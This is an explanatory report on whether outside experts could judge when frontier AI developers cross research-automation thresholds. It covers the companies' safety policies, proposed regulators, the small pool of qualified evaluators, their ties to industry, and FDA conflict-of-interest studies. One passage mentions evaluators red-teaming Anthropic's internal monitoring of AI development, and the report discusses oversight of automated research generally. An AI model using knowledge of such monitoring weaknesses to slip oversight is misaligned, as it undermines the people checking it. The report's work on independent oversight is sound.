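# Can an independent panel be staffed to judge AI research automation?

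## What would a panel on AI research automation have to decide?

AI research automation means AI systems doing, or greatly speeding up, the research and engineering that produces new AI models. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, pursue it openly. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the end point, at which models design and build the next generation with little human intervention. Some people hope such systems would work out how to make AI reliably follow human intentions, but many safety experts fear that AI's abilities would grow faster than anyone's means of controlling them.

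Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined thresholds of AI research automation that call for stronger precautions. A determination is a formal finding on whether a developer has crossed such a threshold, and each developer currently makes its own. Several proposals would give some or all of that job to outsiders. Whether enough suitable outsiders exist depends on what they would have to judge.

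### The work, and the agents' share of it

A team with an idea for making a model reason better first has to decide whether the idea deserves scarce computing time. It then designs an experiment, writes the training code and the tests that will score the result, launches the run, and watches it for faults. Finally, it interprets the results and tries to persuade colleagues to put the idea into the company's next main model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides research work in much the same way, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate.

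OpenAI's researchers now hand much of the middle of that list to agents, AI systems that carry out many-step tasks on a computer. In January 2026 the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they also did a good deal of troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, and one team had stopped holding office hours for colleagues with stuck experiments. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what agents produced. People set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided what to scale up. They also intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

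In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported later figures from OpenAI in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They show that the agents' ability is uneven. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and passed 79% of checks on training runs, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of a finished model.

A panel would have to judge whether a large number is also informative. OpenAI's most striking figure is that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Kahn described this as more than three days of research output per human day. But OpenAI was measuring how long agents ran, in eight-hour units, and an agent can run all night without producing anything useful. OpenAI warns that progress probably won't keep pace with such metrics, because the tasks that agents do worst become the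 bottleneck, and computing power may become one too.

### One threshold in full

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a panel the most material to use. The policy is a voluntary framework, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026. Its threshold is met if Anthropic determines that either of two conditions is true.

One question for a panel is whether Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all of their work for $5 billion would qualify. No developer is going to replace all its researchers to test this, so the panel would have to judge what would happen from tests on separate tasks.

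The other is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the normal rate, and automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues.

Doubling is a more demanding condition than it sounds. Anthropic's example supposes that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. The two multiply to a ninefold "effective scaleup", roughly the growth in computing power that would have brought the same improvement with unchanged algorithms. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, and because the gains compound, the result is 81-fold and not 18-fold:

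- normal year: 3 × 3 = 9
- doubled rate: 9 × 9 = 81

If computing power still only triples in the year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to reach an 81-fold gain overall (3 × 27 = 81). That is three threefold gains in a row, so algorithmic progress would have to run at three times its usual speed. Doubling every researcher's productivity might fall far short of that, and Anthropic notes that doubling inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress. Version 3.0 of the policy confused readers on this point by referring to compressing two years of progress into one, and in April Anthropic (2026) explained that it meant doubled progress in capabilities, not doubled productivity.

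Some of this is measurement. A developer can count its chips and score its models on tests. The rest is harder.

The panel would first have to decide how fast progress normally is. Anthropic's threshold is double both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant AI contributions. Doubling the rate means making two normal years' gains in one, so the bar for a year is the square of the normal annual gain. A 50-fold gain would fall short if the normal gain is ninefold (a bar of 81) but cross the bar if it is sixfold (a bar of 36), so a modest disagreement about a normal year can change the answer. Now that agents are in daily use, nobody is likely to collect new data on how fast progress is without significant AI contributions.

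People also disagree about whether any speed-up has happened yet. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that Anthropic's benchmarking puts its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trendline, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

Then there is the cause. An 81-fold year can come about in quite different ways:

| Growth in computing power | Gain in algorithms | Total | What doubled the rate |
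|---|---|---|---|
| 27× | 3× | 81× | computing power alone |
| 9× | 9× | 81× | both |
| 3× | 27× | 81× | algorithms alone |

The first row probably fails Anthropic's test, since the policy separates automation from other factors such as extra computing power and headcount. The third row might pass, unless the company had also doubled its staff or hit on one very good idea. Two careful people could disagree about the second row even with the same evidence. The test requires only that it be "plausible" that automation made a substantial contribution, which is a low bar, but someone still has to judge whether a case meets it.

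The panel would have to forecast whether the acceleration will feed on itself. IFP says it might not, because data could run short or the skills that models gain on problems with checkable answers could fail to carry over to messier ones. An auditor with no background in AI could check the chip counts, but judging the baseline, the cause and whether the acceleration will continue probably requires someone who has recently run large training projects, or has worked very closely with people who have.

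### Different lines, each drawn and judged at home

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. "Critical" means either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. OpenAI's multiplier is therefore five, compared with Anthropic's two. OpenAI was preparing another version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of September 2025, gave no multiplier. One of its levels was AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and another was a model able to automate the work of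 any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. The same facts could therefore put one company over its threshold and leave another below its own. A panel covering all three companies would need to set a common threshold or apply each company's own.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body in Anthropic's governance, normally learn of the decision afterwards. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards to require. Findings about a model's risks can come quickly. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out that a model had critical cyberattack capabilities.

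Whoever appoints a panel would have to tell it whether to judge if a model has crossed a threshold or if crossing it can be ruled out. With evidence this soft, the two questions can easily get different answers. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier and lower threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". This admission by the company that made the assessment is a fairly strong argument for a second opinion. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research institute GovAI, comments that the risk reports Anthropic now publishes still rely largely on self-reporting.

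### Proposals to bring in outsiders

Anthropic says in its policy that third-party governance is probably the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry. Third parties, rather than the AI companies themselves, would decide which safety arguments are adequate.

IFP would first have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, write guidelines that include thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated AI research. CAISI would take public input from developers, chip companies and outside evaluators such as METR, a research organisation that has made its own estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. IFP wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and the power to place its staff inside the companies. It thinks full automation might only keep the present trend going, and it does not argue that today's automation justifies intervention.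 It wants the thresholds ready in advance, partly because people who disagree about how fast AI will progress might still agree on what to do if a threshold is crossed.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants a regulator with legal powers. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would require each large developer to file a confidential report every quarter on how far it has automated its research, and another within four business days of any material change. ARI wants the reports to rest on numbers that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work, with the companies' own estimates, such as hours of researcher-equivalent labour, only as a supplement. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would also require confidential reports to the government, on risks from internal use of models.

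Government examiners would do the checking, in teams like those the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest American banks. Accredited private verifiers might later help judge whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, but only the government would judge whether that framework is good enough.

ARI expects the government to run short of examiners' time before it runs short of competence. That assumption is open to question, because ARI also writes that developers have the deepest technical expertise. Its remedy, dedicated funding and special hiring authority, addresses pay but not where the candidates would come from. A panel of outside experts could fit into either plan, but it would have to recruit from the same pool of people.

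### What a finding would set in motion

Under Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold calls for much heavier precautions. The company plans to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development activity, and to publish risk reports that at least one "disinterested" outside party reviews. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security that could probably keep out even top-tier states, though it does not promise to reach that level alone. The timing of outside review is awkward. Apart from reviews that the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests, Anthropic is firmly obliged to bring in an outside reviewer only after it has concluded that its own model crossed the threshold, and only if it has significantly redacted the public report.

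At OpenAI's "Critical" level, a model needs adequate safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. The cyber finding gives some idea of the disruption this could cause. In the week after August 7, when preliminary evidence led OpenAI to restrict its Astra model, the computing power allocated to the Astra class in the affected training work fell by 59.2%, and about 85% of that went to other models. Under IFP's plan, a breach would lead the government to consider steering computing power and researchers away from automated AI research and towards safety work, society's defences and wider use of existing AI. Under ARI's plan, senior officials could halt dangerous development for 72 hours, and for longer if they went to court within that time.

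If the panel wrongly answers "yes", it could hold up valuable research at one company while its rivals carry on. If it wrongly answers "no", a developer could continue past the point where people can still check what its systems are doing. Either answer may change the company's share price, so a panel member who owned shares would have a financial stake in the decision.

### The vocabulary of conflicts

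A conflict of interest is a financial or personal tie that could make a person's judgement less reliable, whether or not it does. For example, an engineer who left Anthropic last spring might still own shares and now work for a non-profit that needs Anthropic's permission to test its models. An appointing body has several ways to handle such a person.

The appointing body can ask for disclosure, where the engineer tells the body or the public about the ties but keeps them. It can require recusal, where the engineer stays out of decisions that affect a party they have ties to. Recusal from Anthropic's case is simple, but a finding against OpenAI might also help Anthropic, so a strict rule could leave the engineer with no cases. Divestment means selling or giving up the shares, but it doesn't address old friendships or the non-profit's need for access. A waiver is official permission to take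 part despite a known conflict, and the body may grant one when it can find nobody else who understands the subject.

The last device is a cooling-off period, a set time that must pass between working for a company and judging it, in either order. It slows the movement of staff between companies and the bodies that oversee them, which ARI also wants to restrict. But work in this field changes so fast that a person's experience can be out of date by the end of the wait. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours in total than its researchers worked, and by mid-August they ran for about three times as many. An engineer who left in May and waited a year would be judging a way of working they had never seen.

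## Who is able to judge it, and what ties do they have to the companies?

The people who know most about AI research automation are those doing the research, and most of them work for the developers. How well a panel could work without them depends on how much of the necessary knowledge people can learn elsewhere.

### What a judge has to know

Judging AI research automation partly requires knowing how companies plan large training runs. A full-size run costs too much to repeat, so researchers test ideas on small models and extrapolate, but many ideas that help a small model do little for a large one. Suppose a company reports that its agents found forty improvements to its training method last quarter. Anyone can ask how many still worked at full size, but it takes experience with such lists to know whether five out of forty is a good result, and developers have little reason to publish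 them.

A judge also has to know where research time goes. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between research scientists, who choose the questions and interpret the results, and research engineers, who build and run the experiments. The report came out of a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

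The split matters because automating one part of a job may speed up the whole only modestly. If engineering takes 80% of a project's time and agents do it ten times faster, the project takes 28% as long as before (20% + 8%), or about 3.6 times as fast. Even instant engineering would make it only five times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. An outsider can do this calculation but needs an estimate of engineering's share of the time, and Toner and colleagues found only limited research on what the work consists of.

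Benchmarks, the standard tests for scoring models, favour tasks with clear instructions and checkable answers because those are easier to write and mark. Much real research is messier. In January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for coming up with research ideas or setting a research direction, the work they ranked as hardest to automate. A realistic test would need something like a copy of a developer's own code and records, which are secret. A test built from public material may already be in the model's training data. Outsiders can learn about these limits without working at a developer, and they probably have less reason to overlook them.

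The hardest part for outsiders is dividing the credit among computing power, staff and AI. Toner and colleagues list evidence that would help: how a company splits its research spending between people, chips and agents, how often staff have to step in, how long the company keeps its best model to itself, and for what fraction of improvements an AI would deserve to be first author. Almost all of this evidence is held inside the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. Most of the evidence an outsider would need to check a verdict therefore seems to be evidence that would also help a competitor.

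Developers themselves think some of the expertise is scarce. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes tests done before the release of gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download and modify. The tests examined whether a malicious actor could retrain the models into something dangerous. OpenAI ran the experiments itself and asked outside assessors only to review the methods, because the work needed infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs".

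That remark was about large worst-case retraining experiments, not research automation, and a developer has an interest in believing that nobody else can do its tests. Still, the remark seems at least as plausible when applied to planning a full-size training run. But the assessors, including METR, spent several weeks on the evidence, and their recommendations changed the final procedure. They improved an experiment they couldn't easily have run themselves, so a panel may not need members who could do a developer's research.

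### Experts who disagree about what would settle it

Experienced people can still disagree about how fast and how far AI will progress. In July 2025, CSET held a closed-door workshop over a day and a half with people from frontier developers, government, universities and civil society. Most of those with strong views expected either rapid progress to extremely advanced systems or slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas.

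Those who expected fast progress and those who expected slow progress could each explain away the evidence against their view. Models at the time were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. The slow camp could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the fast camp could blame the software tools and predict a quick catch-up. When AI took over more research tasks, the fast camp expected this to drive the automation of the rest. The slow camp suspected that these were simply the easiest tasks to describe and mark, in which case quick progress on them only meant that AI would stall sooner on the harder ones.

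The two camps pictured research progress differently. In one picture, AI does a growing share of the work and the gains compound, so a 20% boost to productivity becomes tenfold and then a hundredfold. In another, AI does just as much of the work, but each advance takes more effort than the last and progress fizzles. People might also keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do. These scenarios can look alike for a long time. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the argument, and that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance. The participants did agree that such an acceleration was possible and worth preparing for.

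The workshop took place almost a year before OpenAI's agents began working more hours than its researchers, so some attendees may have changed their minds. But the evidence hasn't become much easier to interpret. In November 2026, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence from Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to combine it.

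Panelists' existing views matter most when the panel has to say whether an acceleration in AI research will lead to further acceleration. A panel drawn entirely from one camp could have no financial conflicts and still give a fairly predictable answer, so an appointing body would have to ask candidates about their views as well as their financial interests.

### How large is the pool?

The number of people able to judge AI research automation depends a lot on what counts as qualified. The useful count includes only people who understand a developer's research as a whole and don't currently work for a developer. Counting all the researchers at the big developers would give far too high a figure. An engineer who has spent three years making chips run faster may know less about the pace of the company's research than a good outside analyst, and could hardly judge their own employer anyway.

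The specialist evaluators employ few people who could judge AI research automation. METR lists 27 technical staff on its website. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) put METR's whole workforce at about 35 in September 2026 and guessed that only a tiny fraction of them work directly on evaluating models. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind each took a METR team of the same size, the three teams would need 18 people, equal to two thirds of METR's technical staff, and a panel would need additional people.

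Besides METR, the pool includes Epoch AI, the safety non-profit Redwood Research, the government institutes, a number of academics, and people who have recently left the developers. These groups overlap. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the CSET report with 13 others, is on METR's technical staff. A reasonable guess is that dozens of people at the specialist non-profits could follow the whole argument, and perhaps a few hundred in all once academics and recent developer staff are added. The number of former developer staff is the most uncertain, and they could well be the largest group.

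The pool of independent evaluators can grow. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, and its *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI labs. But a non-profit has no shares to offer, so it can match only part of what a developer pays. The most useful recruits would also come from the developers, so hiring them would move people from one group to the other, and they would bring their ties to their former employers with them.

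### People who work for the developers, or used to

Current staff know the most because they can see the failed runs, the internal scores and the arguments over computing power. But they also have salaries, shares, careers and friends at the company. They would make good witnesses, but it is hard to see them as judges of their own employer. They could in principle judge a rival company, but they would see its secrets and might gain if it had to slow down.

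Former staff look better, and they may be the best informed outsiders for a year or so after leaving. The main problem is that they may still own shares in the company. AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares, or in rights to shares, which typically vest (become the employee's own) gradually over several years. Someone who leaves normally keeps whatever has vested.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell because there is no open market in them and the company's rules usually restrict transfers. Holders sell mainly through tender offers, in which the company or an investor offers to buy shares at a fixed price during a set period. The company has considerable influence over when these offers happen, how much each person may sell and whether former employees can take part.

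A former employee who is willing to sell all their shares may therefore be unable to. For example, an engineer with $5 million of vested shares might be allowed to sell at most a fifth of them in the next tender offer, leaving $1 million in cash, before tax, and $4 million in company shares. If an appointing body required full divestment, the engineer could comply only with the company's permission.

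A stock market listing eventually solves this problem, but it can make it worse first. Existing shareholders usually agree to a lock-up, which bars them from selling for a period after the listing, often about six months. During that time, the engineer still holds shares whose public price moves with the news. A determination could move the price either way, since investors might take a finding that Anthropic had automated its research as a warning of regulation or as proof of a technical lead.

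People leaving Google DeepMind can sell their vested shares when they like, because its parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded. A rule requiring panel members to sell all their shares in the company they judge would therefore be much harder for former employees of private developers to meet, although they may know just as much.

### Academics

University researchers know statistics and experimental design, and they tend to question benchmarks. Few have run a training project as large as a frontier developer's. They are also less independent of the companies than their job titles suggest.

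In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Of these, 27.65% had at least one author affiliated with a company, and by 2024 the share was more than one in three. The share was highest at prestigious conferences, with 35% at EMNLP compared with 18% at workshops. Only about a tenth of the papers with a company author came entirely from companies, and the rest also had authors from universities and other institutions.

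This measure is crude because it counts only the affiliations printed on a paper, so it misses grants, past jobs and shares. It also counts academics who once wrote a paper with someone at Google, though they are not obviously unfit to judge Anthropic. A narrower measure gives a much smaller number. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) looked only for direct industry funding that papers acknowledge, and found it in 11% of papers at top AI conferences in 2020 and 9% in 2022. The fall may only mean that companies were publishing less at those conferences, not that they were withdrawing from the field.

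Choosing panelists means considering the ties they have built up over their careers, not just those behind a single paper. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compared the technology industry's funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites it for the finding that a large majority of the computer science faculty studied had at some point taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. Those companies included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but also Samsung and Uber, and did not include Anthropic. A grant from Samsung would hardly matter to a panel on research automation, so the finding overstates the problem here, though nobody can say by how much without going through the names.

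The most experienced researchers may also have the most ties to the companies. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) covers a different field that also depends on a few companies for its material. Of 1,210 authors, 14% had ties to Meta. Authors with three or more papers in the journals studied were likely to have ties that they should disclose, and those with six or more almost always did. If AI research is similar, a body that appointed the academics with the longest publication lists would unintentionally select for industry ties.

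Papers can't be relied on to reveal those ties, either. Bosten and Kleinberg point out that the main association for language-processing research didn't require authors to declare conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues examined an article calling for AI policy based on strong evidence, and found that five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed company affiliations. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. A note was later added to the article saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't name them.

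Abdalla and Abdalla want to go further than disclosure and favour "sequestration", which means ending or sharply reducing the ties to companies themselves. Universities have good reasons to adopt this as a long-term aim, but as an entry rule for a panel that has to meet next year, it would probably exclude most of the senior academics likely to be invited.

Few universities can afford much computing power, and Bosten and Kleinberg see the need for it, and for data, as a reason the field relies on companies. A professor with no shares or consulting income may still have doctoral students whose experiments use free computing credits from a developer.

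### Non-profit evaluators

METR and similar groups know the most about measuring what AI agents can do, and they have seen more of the developers' internal evidence than nearly any other outsiders. They have also been the most careful to limit financial ties to the companies. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It does accept free use of the companies' models, in the form of "significant free tokens" (tokens are the small units of text by which developers charge for use).

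SE Gyges argues that this is not independence, because tokens are the main thing the companies sell and the ones METR gets are worth millions of dollars. The argument is fair, but METR's reliance on the companies for access seems a bigger problem. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably buy many tokens itself. It can't buy access to unreleased models, internal records or the staff who could explain them, and its assessments are worth reading because of that access. A developer that disliked a report could answer METR's questions more slowly or ask another evaluator next time.

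OpenAI set out its terms for outside assessors in November 2025. It offers all of them payment, in cash or in credits for its models, though some decline. The payment never depends on the result. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, to protect secrets and check accuracy. These terms don't require a favourable verdict, but assessors who want to be invited back have a reason to be tactful.

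Personal ties are harder to measure. SE Gyges quotes a disclosure by METR that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some company staff. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated people at the audited firm would normally have to step aside. By that standard, many people in the field would have to step aside, because they went to the same few universities, share houses and meet at the same parties. Disclosing the ties counts in METR's favour but does not remove them.

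The prospect of a future job also gives evaluators a reason to favor the companies. Their skills are useful to developers, which can offer shares on top of a salary. A 28-year-old evaluator who might apply to Anthropic in two years could hurt their chances by embarrassing it, and no financial disclosure form would show this conflict of interest.

### Government institutes

Staff at CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, are public employees and are not paid by developers, but both institutes have hired former developer staff for senior technical roles. In April 2024 Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. He had led work at OpenAI on aligning language models and had then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. In the same year the British institute hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI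 and Google DeepMind, as its research director.

Choosing people without such experience would have been strange, and a past job is a weaker tie than a present one. But the government institutes don't provide a separate supply of experts. They aren't entirely separate from the non-profits either, since METR names the British institute as both a partner and a donor. A panel that paired a METR employee with an official from the British institute to balance its sources of expertise would be less varied than it seemed.

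### Donors who own shares

Non-profit evaluators depend largely on donations, so their donors' investments also matter. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published in November, maps these links for members of the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum is a group of twelve research organisations that also publishes AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Bak-Coleman finds a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move freely among all of them. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put large sums into AI safety.

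Page Hedley runs an evaluator called Guidelight. Hedley was a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, a research fellow at CSET and the director of the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity that METR lists among its funders.

SE Gyges traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is the main source of grants for non-profit work on AI. SE Gyges writes that Coefficient's primary funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center when METR was still part of it. SE Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut this tie, but notes that METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. SE Gyges suspects the money was meant for METR all along, but admits there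 is no proof.

Epoch AI has a more direct link. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists grants from Coefficient totaling at least $34.6 million since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. A panel would probably rely heavily on Epoch, because Epoch's benchmarking showed no recent speed-up where Anthropic's own showed one.

Donors who own shares in Anthropic decide whether to renew an evaluator's grant, and over the years they help decide which evaluators exist. They may not control what an evaluator finds, however. Bak-Coleman's map contains no case of a donor changing a finding, and Epoch's disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that this financial link doesn't determine results.

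Bak-Coleman expects the objection that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that the former employees have sold their shares, but replies that the structure matters more than any individual's conduct or intentions, and that the public has to be able to trust it. Bak-Coleman borrows a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published the full details, and then asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies.

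The oil comparison is effective but a little misleading. Many of these donors gave money because they were afraid of what AI might do, so any influence they have could push evaluators towards finding danger, while a holding in Anthropic might push the other way. The direction of any bias is hard to predict, but that doesn't make the evaluators disinterested. The map also puts side by side ties as different as an advisory post held years ago and a grant that pays half of an organisation's salaries. Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to draw it and invites corrections, so an appointing body should look into each link, including what share of the evaluator's budget comes from one donor, how large that donor's stake is, and who would receive the proceeds.

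### Evaluators inside the companies

Until the autumn of 2026, outside evaluators mostly worked remotely or made short visits. In March METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring to find its weaknesses. In October it described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. The most advanced case is a six-person team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that they have company equipment and workspace. A fuller account in Japanese, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026), reports that they have roughly the same access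 as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The rest of METR is kept separate from the team's work.

METR can publish its analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can demand redactions in categories defined beforehand, and it makes the final decision on what falls into them, but METR can say publicly how much access it had. These terms address part of the criticism SE Gyges made a month earlier, but not the complaint that Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably ask it to leave.

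The team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because it considers such details seldom relevant to assessing danger and a serious leak risk, since evaluators also work with other companies. It can approve exceptions, but judging research automation might require them quite often. Someone deciding whether people or agents were responsible for a 27-fold gain in algorithms would want to know what the improvements were, and some are likely to be architectural.

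Even a narrower review takes a lot of labour. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, earlier reviewed the chemical and biological section of one Anthropic risk report. According to 春夏冬, SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. A panel covering three developers would have to do such work repeatedly, on questions with less settled methods.

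Funding for the embedded teams is still unsettled. Anthropic is discussing trials in which METR and other non-profits would pay for some of the work themselves. It also has a commercial arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, led by Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, more than twice what IFP proposes giving CAISI.

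*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from government. Neither source exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) stated that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough that Anthropic's fees may be a small part of its income. But because it takes those fees and has built so much of its own work on Anthropic's product, it meets these criteria poorly. METR meets them better, though it depends on Anthropic for access.

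Accenture has plenty of people, unlike METR. But Anthropic says the firm's contribution is its understanding of how businesses use AI, and lists its tasks as testing models and their safeguards and assessing the models' alignment. None of that requires knowing how fast a frontier developer's research would have gone without AI.

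## Do ties to industry change what experts conclude?

Most people who could judge AI research automation have some tie to a frontier developer, but the tie is a problem only if it changes what they conclude. The best evidence comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve drugs. Members report their financial interests and vote in public, so researchers can compare members' interests with their votes.

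### Votes on new drugs

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined all 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict. Of all individual appearances at these meetings, 28% came with a conflict, most often consulting work or investments. Members were recused in only 1% of their appearances.

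They then recalculated the votes at 76 meetings that had a suitable yes-or-no vote on a product, leaving out everyone with a conflict. The margin would have been less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, typically by three votes, and more favourable at eight. The result wouldn't have been reversed at any of the 76.

The 31-to-8 split is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. If a committee votes 12–0 for a drug and three of the twelve members have conflicts, removing their votes shrinks the margin from twelve to nine even if nobody was biased. Many of the votes were unanimous, which also helps explain why removing the conflicted members' votes changed no result.

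Members with conflicts of interest can change the outcome of a close vote. At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, 93% of the votes from people who had taken consulting fees from the makers favoured the drugs, compared with 56% of the votes from people without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the panel would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. This meeting fell outside the period that Lurie and colleagues studied, and it became famous because the two groups voted so differently, so it doesn't show what usually happens.

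Ties to the sponsor, the company whose drug was under review, made no detectable difference to how individual members voted, but only 11 meetings could be used to test this. Members with ties to a competitor were about 20% more likely to vote for the drug, although a new rival product would presumably hurt the competitor. The FDA found this reassuring because these members were voting against their own financial interest. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any drug company might reflect a generally favourable attitude to the industry. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), produced under a contract with the FDA, extended the analysis to early 2008 and found no evidence that members tended to vote for their own interests. That supports the FDA's reading but doesn't rule out the explanation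 Lurie and colleagues suggested.

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), a much larger study, did find a bias. It analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. Compared with members who had no ties, members whose only financial interest was in the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, which was not a statistically significant difference.

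Odds ratios are easy to misread. Suppose a member with no ties has a 50% chance of voting for a drug:

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Advisory board, sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

Several ties may do less harm than one because someone who works for five companies can risk annoying one of them, and a vote that helps one client may hurt another. Companies also compete for the best-known experts, so having many clients may partly reflect standing in the field. Consistent with the first explanation, The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016) found that committee members who took honoraria (fees for talks and similar work) from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to favour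 the sponsor than members with no ties.

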